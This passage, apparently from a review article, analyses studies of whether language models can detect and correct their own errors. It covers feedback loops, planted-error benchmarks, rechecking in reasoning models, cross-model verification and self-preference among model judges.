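| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

New attempts without any criticism did about as well as most of the feedback loops. GPT-4 often produced a correct solution in 15 attempts, but it needed the program to identify which one was correct. Choosing the most common solution didn't help because it usually wasn't the correct one. The gains from using the program are practical, since a few lines of code can check a colouring, whereas the answer key in the maths experiments is unavailable in real use. But because the program does the checking, these gains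 aren't evidence that the model can assess its own reasoning.

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), an earlier paper on the same graphs, shows how the loop went wrong. GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the 100 graphs, but in 39 of those cases it rejected the colouring because it wrongly claimed that two vertices of the same colour were connected. The remaining one was not rejected only because it came after the last check. In the later paper's separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of correct colourings and 6.5% of incorrect ones. By the precision formula, a colouring it accepted was less likely to be correct than one picked at random.

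Blocksworld is an exception. GPT-4's verdicts there were fairly good (it accepted 85% of correct plans and 19% of incorrect ones), and judging itself raised its score from 40 to 55. More detailed feedback also helped. GPT-4 solved 87 problems when told the first error in its plan, compared with 60 when told only that the plan was wrong. Stechly and colleagues write that the level of feedback made very little difference, which is true of the other three problems but not of this one. The Game of 24 is harder to explain, because GPT-4 accepted 79% of correct solutions and only 10% of incorrect ones, yet judging itself didn't help. However, those rates come from a test that included many easier puzzles, so they may have been worse on the hard ones it had to solve.

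### Were the prompts to blame?

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argue that the negative results come from badly designed experiments. They say that prompting a model to "find problems" implies that there are problems. In one example, a model correctly answers that one can find a snake in tall grass in a field. When told to find problems, it responds that snakes also live elsewhere and changes its answer to "tropical forest". When asked neutrally whether its answer is the most appropriate one, it keeps "field". They also blame sampling temperature, since randomness can change a model's judgment of its own answer.

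They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on six question sets at temperature zero. With the prompts that Huang and colleagues had used, GPT-4-Turbo's average accuracy fell from 89.1% to 80.5% and Llama's from 73.8% to 62.1%. With neutral prompts, all four models improved by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The wording of the prompt caused much of the drop, so the 2023 figures shouldn't be read as the rate at which models normally make their answers worse.

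The evidence that models can actually correct themselves is much weaker. GPT-3.5's gain of 0.08 points on CommonSenseQA amounts to one question. Its overall gain is 38 answers out of about 3,500, and 16 of the 38 came from the 100 HotpotQA questions. Liu and colleagues report statistically significant average gains, but they give no error bars and note that GPT-4's answers vary a lot even at temperature zero.

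Temperature can't be the main explanation either. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, it affected GPT-3.5 but hardly affected GPT-4-Turbo. Huang and colleagues had also run GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature zero, with fairly neutral prompts such as "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", and still found no improvement. With that prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 91.0%. In Liu and colleagues' test, it rose from 94.5% to 95.0%, so both changes were only half a percentage point.

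Gains were larger in a follow-up with Qwen 2.5 models, where the 14-billion-parameter version rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K after review. But its first answers were less accurate than those of the 3-billion-parameter version, which scored 85.2%. Something had evidently gone wrong with the larger model's first answers, and the review may have fixed that problem rather than errors in reasoning.

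*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the conditions for a convincing test of self-correction. The first answer should be the best the model can give with the same information, and the answer key should play no part in the revision. Anyone who claims that revision is the better method should compare it with alternatives that use similar computation. The survey, which covers work up to May 2024, found no study that met these conditions and showed prompted models correcting themselves on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training, and on a few tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can verify the names one at a time.

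Liu and colleagues did not use the answer key and asked for reasoning in the first answer, but they compared revised answers only with first answers. Their revision method takes three calls to the model, as many as a vote among three answers. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.6% to 77.9%. When Huang and colleagues tested an older version of GPT-3.5, a vote among three answers raised accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%.

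They also give a modest explanation of why review works, likening it to chain-of-thought prompting because the critique gives the model more text to reason from. When GPT-3.5 first answered without reasoning and then reasoned during its review, its accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.35% to 75.92%, the same score it got when it reasoned from the start.

### Repeating the same kind of mistake

Accuracy can also improve without the model correcting what was wrong. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. A valid new item needed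 a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't copy an existing item. Three language models judged the items, and an item failed if any of them objected.

The models produced four items in each of 64 sessions, then explained why the rejected ones had failed and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%. It rose from 17% to 28% when models had to invent items, and from 29% to 60% when they could look for existing trick questions outside the test.

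The judges told each model which items had failed, so this isn't strictly intrinsic self-correction. The models retried only those items, so the pass rate couldn't fall. If retries had succeeded as often as first attempts, the overall rate would have reached about 41% without any learning from the critique. For invented items, it would have reached 31%, which is more than the models achieved. The comparison is rough because failed items may come from harder sessions, but it suggests that most of the gain came from having a second try. Simply asking the models to replace the failed items also worked about as well as two of the three kinds of self-written advice.

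When a retry failed, it failed in the same way as the first attempt 85% of the time. A few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced 75%, so only the excess of about 11 points is evidence that models repeated their mistakes. In one case, o4-mini proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads and asserted that it wasn't part of the test, although it is. On the retry, the model defended the riddle again and proposed it a second time.

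The study by Weatherhead and colleagues doesn't show that reasoning models gained more or less than the others. The results for individual models give an average gain of about 0.22 for both groups. The paper reports 0.036 for reasoning models and 0.111 for the others, but these numbers can't be right, because the average gain over all models was 0.211. The study's labels are also uncertain, since the judges agreed only moderately with human raters.

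### Revision in recent models

In June 2026, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, ran the protocol on five newer models at temperature zero, without outside feedback. Their results are much more favourable than those from 2023. One task was SAT, where the solver must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check by substitution. Another was the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), where checking an answer may take as much expertise as finding it. The shares of right answers lost and wrong answers fixed follow from the counts in the paper:

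| | SAT: accuracy before → after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | HLE: accuracy before → after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 6% | 50% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 63% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 0% | 74% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 1% | 68% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 63% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 1% | 58% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 52% | 19% |
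| Gemini Pro (3 for SAT, 2.5 for HLE) | 97% → 100% | 0% | 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 27% | 16% |

On SAT, the models kept nearly all their right answers and corrected at least half of the wrong ones, which the title of Huang and colleagues' paper would have ruled out. Accuracy also rose on HLE, although four of the five models lost more than half of their right answers. Those four improved overall only because they had so few right answers to lose. If a model corrected wrong answers and lost right ones at DeepSeek's rates, revision would lower its accuracy whenever it started above about 22%. The early finding that review puts right answers at risk therefore still holds where the model can't easily check them.

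Results on BBEH, a set of harder reasoning tasks, follow the same pattern. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy it was to verify answers in each subtask, and the ratings correlated with the gain from revision (rank correlation 0.65). Revision helped little or lowered scores on subtasks that were hard to verify and required little reasoning, such as recommending films. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the familiar tendency to treat a request for review as a request for change. It replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result.

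The researchers chose tasks that they expected to suit revision, so the gains don't represent everyday use. They also left comparisons with repeated sampling to future work. A vote among repeated samples might therefore match some of these gains with the same amount of compute, as it did in 2023. That would not be very surprising on SAT, because a program that checks the formula could pick out a correct solution from a set of samples without any self-assessment by the model.

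*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that, beyond some point, longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models, both with and without reasoning training. Hard questions may prompt longer reviews, so length may not be the cause.

Gemini Pro had the highest first-answer accuracy and gained only one to three points on SAT, BBEH and HLE. Stav and colleagues suggest that such a model may already correct itself while it reasons, before its first answer, so an instruction to review would add a second check. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about the reasoning models it tests, but cautions that comparing models this way can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

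## Planted errors and spontaneous rechecking in reasoning models

Comparing a reasoning model's first and second answers misses any correction it makes before the first answer. Finding every mistake in thousands of long chains of reasoning and checking whether the model later corrected it would take a lot of work, and Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* that it is hard even to define where such a chain goes wrong. So researchers often plant an error. In the pencil problem, for example, they could take the start of a solution, change 17 × 24 = 408 to 17 × 24 = 398, put the altered text where the model's own output would be, and let the model continue. If the final answer is 350 and not 340, the model has recovered. Planting the error lets researchers know where it is and what kind it is, and give every model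 the same one.

### One error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether it matters whose turn contains the error. The same wrong text appears either in the model's own output, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, to which the model replies. A model that corrects the user's error but not its own evidently had the knowledge it needed.

The benchmark has three levels: 286 trivial questions with wrong answers (1 + 1 = 3), 1,313 grade-school maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 wrote a mistake, and 448 solutions to harder problems with genuine mistakes by a language model. The blind-spot rate is

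blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model still reaches the right final answer. If accuracy for user errors is zero, the blind spot counts as zero. The table gives average accuracy for 14 open models without reasoning training.

| | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's output | Error in the model's output, then "Wait" |
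|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Genuine model errors | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%. This is a different measure from the share of errors the models failed to correct, which was nearly 82% on grade-school maths. Results varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own output, while Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off corrected 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

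Appending "Wait" to the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. With the same weights, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time with reasoning off, 86.8% with "Wait" added, and 84.3% with reasoning on, which shows that the model could already fix these errors.

It is less clear that the models were unable to recognize their own errors. Some of the gap may arise because a model can end its turn after "The answer is 3" but has to reply to a user's message. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation, and limits the claim to conversational role rather than authorship. "Wait" is also a hint that something is wrong. Every item contains an error, so a model that took back whatever came before "Wait" would score well. The benchmark measures how often models fix wrong answers but not how often they keep right ones,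 and the harm from the "find problems" prompts in earlier experiments came from models changing right answers to wrong ones.

### The explanation from training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to chat models' training examples, in which people write polished answers without making and correcting mistakes. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several collections of training examples. In five ordinary collections, the median example had none, and 95% of examples had at most one. In two large collections of reasoning chains from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

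Those collections differ in many other ways, so Tsui also ran an experiment. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning chains cut its average blind spot by 76%. The model improved on maths even though more than 98% of the chains were about other subjects, which suggests that it learned a habit rather than new knowledge. The ratio slightly overstates the improvement. On grade-school maths, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's output, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message. The blind spot fell from 97% to 35%, and would still have fallen to 44% if accuracy on errors in the user's message had not changed.

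So training data can produce the behaviour. It is less clear whether the corrections in the chains cause it. Tsui attributes a large share of the effect to them, but notes that the comparison data still contained some elimination of wrong options, which closely resembles self-correction.

Tsui also averaged the difference in Llama-3.1-8B's activations between the two conditions and subtracted it from the activations while the model processed an error in its own output. This raised the model's accuracy on grade-school maths from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The word "Wait" barely shifted the activations in this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

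### Do ordinary models recover?

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict these findings. The researchers had seven models each write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then changed a number, an operator or a phrase, and the original model finished the solution. The researchers report "robust" self-correction, even in models without reasoning training.

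In Silver and colleagues' results on GSM8K, the grade-school set, the five ordinary models scored 88 to 96% when left alone and 9 to 43% after the change. Their average after the change was 23%, close to the 18% in Tsui's test. "Robust" fits only the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which went from 96.4% to 89.3%. The two studies found much the same thing but described it in opposite ways, because Tsui compares recovery with how models treat a user's error, and Silver and colleagues compare it with earlier claims that ordinary models can hardly correct themselves at all.

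Both studies tested the same two ordinary models. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer after an error in their own output.

| | GSM8K, Tsui | GSM8K, Silver and colleagues | Competition maths, Tsui | Competition maths, Silver and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.5% | 43.1% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 58.0% | 41.8% | 15.4% | 54.0% |

On grade-school maths neither study is consistently more favourable. On competition maths there is a wide gap, and the type of error probably explains much of it. Tsui used genuine mistakes by a language model there, whereas Silver and colleagues used small artificial changes. (Tsui's problems may also be harder, since a model had already failed them.)

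Many of the artificial changes contradict the question. In one problem a carton holds 15 servings of ice cream, and the altered solution changes this to 20. A model can correct this by copying the number from the question again, without judging any reasoning. Some recoveries show no sign of judgement. Nemo 12B divided by 15 straight after the statement that a carton holds 20, with no mention of the discrepancy. Gemma 2 27B continued the altered expression "125 pounds − 498 pounds" with "= 623 pounds", which is the sum of the two numbers. Both count as self-correction because the final answer is right.

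The style of the text before the error also mattered, at least for one early reasoning model. QwQ 32B Preview recovered on 66.4% of GSM8K problems when it had written that text itself and on 24.0% when Llama 405B had written it. With Llama's text, it often failed to start its usual self-questioning. R1's recovery rates were nearly the same, at 89.3% and 87.0%.

### Reasoning models under interference

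Von Recum and colleagues ran a much larger test on reasoning models. They took nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, cut each model's own reasoning chain at one of five points, interfered with it in one of seven ways, and sampled eight continuations. The two mildest kinds of interference were adding a correct step written by another model and paraphrasing the chain so far. Two others inserted random characters or a Wikipedia paragraph, and the three adversarial ones added a wrong step, a false mathematical claim or the opening of an unrelated chain.

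In most conditions, the majority of continuations gave the right answer on nearly every problem in maths, science and logic. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps, with room to reason between them. But the researchers had kept only problems that all the models solved when undisturbed. The test therefore shows that a reasoning model can recover from planted errors on problems it can already solve, but not how it handles problems at the edge of its ability, where most natural errors occur.

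Yang and colleagues got a far worse result with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from the same DeepSeek family. They inserted text at the start of the models' thinking, sometimes a complete wrong solution by a 1.5-billion-parameter model and sometimes reasoning about a different question. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92%. The larger models almost always recognised irrelevant reasoning when asked about it directly, but they tended to continue the same reasoning when it appeared in their own thinking.

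The researchers read 30 of the 70B model's failures after a short irrelevant opening. In 28, the model continued the irrelevant line of reasoning. In 29, it rechecked its work at least once, but it checked only a step within the irrelevant problem, not whether it was solving the right one. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after wrong solutions and full-length chains about a slightly altered question, though accuracy there still reached at most about half its normal level. An instruction to look for mistakes had almost no effect.

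The text around a planted step seems to matter more than whether the step is wrong or merely irrelevant. In von Recum and colleagues' test, the model's own sound reasoning usually came before a single bad step, so the model could return to that reasoning. In Yang and colleagues' test, the model had no earlier reasoning of its own, and the planted text could run all the way to a final answer. One planted wrong solution ends with a statement that its calculation can be trusted. The choice of problems also adds to the gap between the results, because Yang and colleagues did not limit their test to problems that every model could solve.

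Von Recum and colleagues also studied how models recover, using a classifier to label whether each of the 20 sentences after an interference expressed doubt. In undisturbed chains, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose sharply after most kinds of interference and returned to normal within about five sentences. After paraphrasing, however, it fell to 7.6%. The paraphrase kept the content but removed the hedging, and the model continued in the same assured tone. The chains of several models became about 60% shorter, and accuracy fell more consistently than under any other interference, although the paraphrase had introduced nothing false.

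A model can express doubt without having detected an error, though. One model also wrote "Wait" after a correct step from another model, checked it, and concluded that it was correct. Forcing models to write "Wait" raised recovery from wrong steps by less than one percentage point on the logic problems, presumably because they recovered anyway, but it raised recovery from an unrelated opening by as much as 20.5 points. Which model had written the chain made little difference to recovery. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of the maths problems when it continued disturbed chains from the smallest model, which recovered on 65.3% on its own. The smallest model did only slightly better with QwQ's chains, at 67.1%.

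### Rechecking that nobody asked for

Recovery from a planted error is weak evidence of how often rechecking changes anything in normal use. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this on unaltered reasoning chains in *First Try Matters*. They gave a second language model the problem and the numbered lines of the chain, and had it list every line that states an answer or a value one trivial step away from one. For example, if the problem asks for a remainder after division by 1,000, a line that gives 123,456 counts as the answer 456. A program then marked each candidate answer right or wrong. People checked 426 of the candidates and accepted 94% of them.

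Kang and colleagues define a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next. A reflection can confirm the earlier answer, right or wrong, or replace it. They studied eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of maths problems. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%.

The models' final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than their first ones, but required many more tokens. Mistral's Magistral Small wrote an average of 9,465 tokens up to its first answer and another 6,477 after it. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its output shrank by 29.9% and its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%.

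The 2% figure understates how useful rechecking is, because it includes reflections on answers that were already right. DeepSeek-R1-0528's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 95.2% at the first answer to 98.4% at the end, which cut its errors by two thirds. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, its accuracy rose from 85.8% to 86.2%, which cut its errors by about 3%. Part of the MATH-500 gain may be spurious, because the extraction goes wrong for about 6% of candidates, and a misread first answer looks like a mistake that the model later fixed. Still, the difference between the two benchmarks fits the self-correction trials, where revision worked best on answers that the model could easily check.

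Models also rechecked more often on easier problems. Qwen3-8B stated an average of 6.9 candidate answers per chain on MATH-500 and 4.3 on AIME 2024, and six of the eight models showed the same tendency. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't focus their rechecking on the problems that need it. However, the pattern holds only for the number of answers, since all eight models wrote more tokens after the first answer on AIME 2024 than on MATH-500. Easy problems take fewer tokens to solve again, so models can recheck them more times in less text.

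A training experiment by Kang and colleagues bears on Tsui's explanation. They collected about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had produced both a chain that repaired a wrong answer and a chain that only confirmed a right one. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on mixtures containing 0 to 100% repairing chains. Whatever the mixture, the chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one stayed between 5.0 and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6 and 4.6% for Qwen. If examples of successful repair taught models to find their errors, these rates should have risen with the share of repairing chains. Training on long chains may teach a model to recheck its work without making it much better at finding errors. Rechecking would be enough to catch many of Tsui's planted errors, which are obvious to a model that looks.

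### Corrections before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' method counts everything up to the first complete answer as "forward reasoning", no matter how many steps the model discarded along the way. If a model corrects its 398 in the pencil problem before it answers 350, the method records one correct candidate answer and no correction.

This is a serious limitation because most of the text comes before the first complete answer. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 12,254 tokens before completing its first answer and 3,705 afterwards. Von Recum and colleagues showed that reasoning models can repair a bad step in the middle of a chain. Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment, described earlier, also suggests that revision within the chain is useful, since removing alternatives and backtracking from R1-Distill's chains made its confidence less accurate.

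The same gap affects Kang and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning mainly improves a model's first attempt. In two open models, this training raised the accuracy of first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the benefit of later reflections grew by only 0.3 and 0.1. Better checking before the first answer would produce the same numbers. The data support the narrower claim that a reasoning model seldom changes a complete answer after stating it.

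### Errors that look right to the model

At temperature zero, a model's own mistakes consist of the tokens it gave the highest probability. A planted error such as 398 will usually have a low probability, which alone may be enough to trigger a recheck. Silver and colleagues concede that this may make their test artificially easy. A more natural test would plant wrong continuations that the model rates as likely, but the team ran the models through online services and couldn't see the token probabilities.

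Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, compared how well models recognise planted errors and natural ones, which models make by themselves. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudokus. A fifth of the training chains contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then tested the models on new planted errors and on natural errors made by counterparts trained only on correct chains. The Qwen model recognised 94% of the planted Sudoku errors and 8% of the natural ones. Gemma recognised 83% of the planted multiplication errors and 20% of the natural ones.

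The planted multiplication errors were fairly realistic. When the researchers drew 10,000 of them for each natural error, at least 95% of the natural errors appeared among the draws, digit for digit. But planting could not reproduce the context of a natural error, which occurs where the model is prone to make it. The models also often recognized an error without correcting it. On multiplication, Qwen flagged 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, and it sometimes flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again. These models had been trained on planted errors, so some of the gap comes from that training, and a model without it might show a smaller gap.

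Tsui ran a check without such training, taking errors that models had made and left uncorrected and showing them to the same models in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8% of cases. Qwen2.5-7B did so for 6.4% of one set of its own maths errors, compared with 89.5% of the planted grade-school errors. The natural errors came from harder problems, but excluding the two olympiad-level sources raised the figure to only 12.5%, on 64 items.

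Models thus left most of their own errors uncorrected even when the errors appeared to be someone else's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models could fix their mistakes if they checked for them. Tsui writes that the 64.5% applies to the controlled design and isn't an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use. The low figures for natural errors are also ambiguous, because a model that doesn't know how to solve a problem can't correct its solution, whoever appears to have written it.

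Planted errors can also make models look worse than they are. A model asked to evaluate a polynomial is unlikely to start reasoning about photosynthesis on its own. If it fails to recover when that opening is planted, the weakness matters mainly when outside text enters its reasoning, for instance through a web search.

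## Checking one's own work compared with checking another model's

When a model accepts its own wrong answer, it may be repeating the original error, or the question may be too hard for any model of its ability. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the task fixed and changing which model checks the answer.

### Three pairings of solver and verifier

Lu and colleagues ran a large comparison of this kind on 37 open models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek series, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The main results cover the 21 models with post-training, the stage that teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions or reason. Three of the nine benchmarks were sets of generated problems: Sudoku grids with 12 empty cells, small logical formulas to satisfy (3SAT), and products of 4 × 4 matrices. The other six covered grade-school and competition maths, everyday reasoning, graduate-level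 science, and the science and social science parts of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

Each verifier read a question and a solution, reasoned about them, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt called every solution a student's answer, so models weren't told when they were checking their own work. In self-verification, a model judged its own solutions. In same-family verification, it judged solutions from models of other sizes in its series, such as a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 checking the 8-billion-parameter version. In cross-family verification, it judged solutions from models in other series.

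Verifier gain, the accuracy of accepted solutions minus the solver's accuracy, was smallest for self-verification and largest when the verifier and solver came from different model families. Better solvers gave more accurate verdicts overall, but they accepted a larger share of wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, and a slightly smaller share from other families. Post-training made Qwen models much better solvers, but they then accepted more of their own errors and gained less from self-verification, while their gains from verifying other families' solutions grew.

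These comparisons vary the solver's accuracy as well as the checker's identity. When a strong model checks its own work, the solutions are already highly accurate, whereas the other families' solutions include many by weaker models. A verifier has less room to improve on an accurate solver, as the precision formula shows.

The false acceptance rate has a similar problem. A strong model's wrong solutions are all on questions it failed, but a weaker model's wrong solutions are often on questions the strong model can answer. The strong model would therefore accept its own errors more often than the weaker model's, even if it had no bias towards its own reasoning. The results are still useful for pairing a weak solver with a strong checker, but they don't isolate the effect of self-checking.

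### Similar solutions and unprompted rechecking

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar solvers and verifiers were. They took the three smallest post-trained models from each of four families and converted every solution into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content. The similarity of two models was the average cosine similarity between their solutions to the same problems. Across 108 cross-family pairs, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from solvers that were more similar to them, and verifier gain was lower. In the 24 same-family pairs, verifiers also accepted more wrong solutions when similarity was higher, but the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

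The researchers repeated the analysis, this time measuring similarity by the probability that the verifier assigned to the solver's text, adjusted for how predictable each solver's text was in general. As similarity increased, false acceptances again rose, cross-family gains fell, and same-family gains rose very slightly.

Lu and colleagues conclude that verifiers are biased towards solutions that resemble their own. But models that write similar solutions may also have similar abilities and struggle with the same questions, so the correlation doesn't show that resemblance causes verifiers to accept a solution. Some cross-family pairs also share an ancestor, because the DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

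They also suggest that self-verification brings small gains because reasoning models have already checked their work. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already fixed the mistakes it can detect, it will accept most of the remaining ones when asked to judge its solution. This would explain both the low gain and the high false acceptance rate without any bias. However, a phrase count doesn't show that the rechecking fixed anything, and Kang and colleagues found that most rechecking after a first answer left the answer unchanged.

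Unprompted rechecking may also explain why these results differ from those of *Mind the Gap*, which found that the benefit of self-verification grew with pretraining compute in base models without reasoning training. In the newer study, too, the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models gained more from checking themselves than Qwen3 and DeepSeek did. The measures also differ, since *Mind the Gap* found growth in the relative gap, whereas verifier gain is absolute and tends to shrink as solvers improve.

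Verification helped most on Sudoku, 3SAT and the two maths benchmarks. It helped less on everyday reasoning, science and social science, where a verifier needs much the same knowledge as the solver. Matrix multiplication has a randomised shortcut for checking, although Lu and colleagues say that, unlike Sudoku, it has none. The shortcut saves little work on 4 × 4 matrices.

### Own errors or hard questions

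Having several models check the same solutions makes it easier to judge how hard the errors themselves are to catch. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators spent over 500 hours labelling the steps of solutions to difficult, open-ended maths problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and each then checked all three models' work. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in either other model's. At least part of this difficulty came from the errors themselves rather than from Gemini checking its own work, since GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, and all three models found Claude's the easiest to catch.

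Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. Claude labelled nearly every step correct, whichever model wrote it.

On most problems, the models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. The two shares would be equal for a verifier that calls every step correct. In those cases, the models must therefore have rejected more wrong steps than right ones, so self-checking added some information, even on problems this hard.

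*Verification Mirage*, the study of medical questions about images, comes closest to directly testing whether models repeat their own errors. Six small open models each judged the wrong answers of all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78 to 93% of its own.

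Repeating the same mistake can explain this, but favoring a named author can't, because the prompt named no author. When the models answered these questions again without seeing the earlier answer, 79.0% of the new answers matched the original error or were compatible with it. The adjustment also doesn't account for whether each verifier could answer each question. A model's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, while other models' errors include some from questions it got right.

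Repeated checking corrected few errors. After five rounds in which each model used its verdicts as feedback, 66.9 to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong but accepted by the verifier. Another 1.5 to 5.9% had become right.

A narrower check worked better than asking for an overall verdict. The same model answered the question again, turned any disagreement with the first answer into one small visual question, and examined the image without seeing either answer. That observation then decided whether the acceptance stood. In a trial, the check withdrew 23.9% of the false acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones. The models could therefore detect some errors that they missed when asked for an overall verdict.

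*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested a model on wrong answers that it had not produced. The model changed 75% of the answers that were hard to recognise as wrong, 93% of the easy ones and 99% of those unrelated to the question. It strongly tended to endorse its own answers, but readily rejected clearly wrong ones. The paper attributes this tendency to the difficulty of judging the answers rather than a fixed habit of agreeing.

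### Preference for one's own output

In related studies, a model compares two answers to the same question, one of them its own. A model that often picks its own answer may be biased, or its answers may be better.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths, factual and programming questions with checkable answers to separate cases where a model rightly prefers its own answer from cases where it wrongly does. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma series compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. Models that were better at solving the questions also judged answers more accurately, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. On MATH-500 pairs with exactly one right answer, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in 96.6% of the cases where it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong,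 it still preferred it 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 96 of 100 such pairs, and it prefers its own answer in all 96 and in three of the other four. Then 97% of its preferences for itself are justified, although it misjudges three quarters of the pairs in which its own answer is wrong. Overall figures for self-preference hide these pairs, which are the ones that matter for catching errors.

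Even the 86% doesn't establish a bias towards the model's own work, because a judge that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to recognise a right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. They counted as self-preference only how much more likely the judge was to vote for its own answer than for the other model's.

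Across 37,448 comparisons, covering reruns of four earlier studies, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. The average conceals large differences between judges:

| Judge and task | Average probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
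| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 33.9% | −5.9 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

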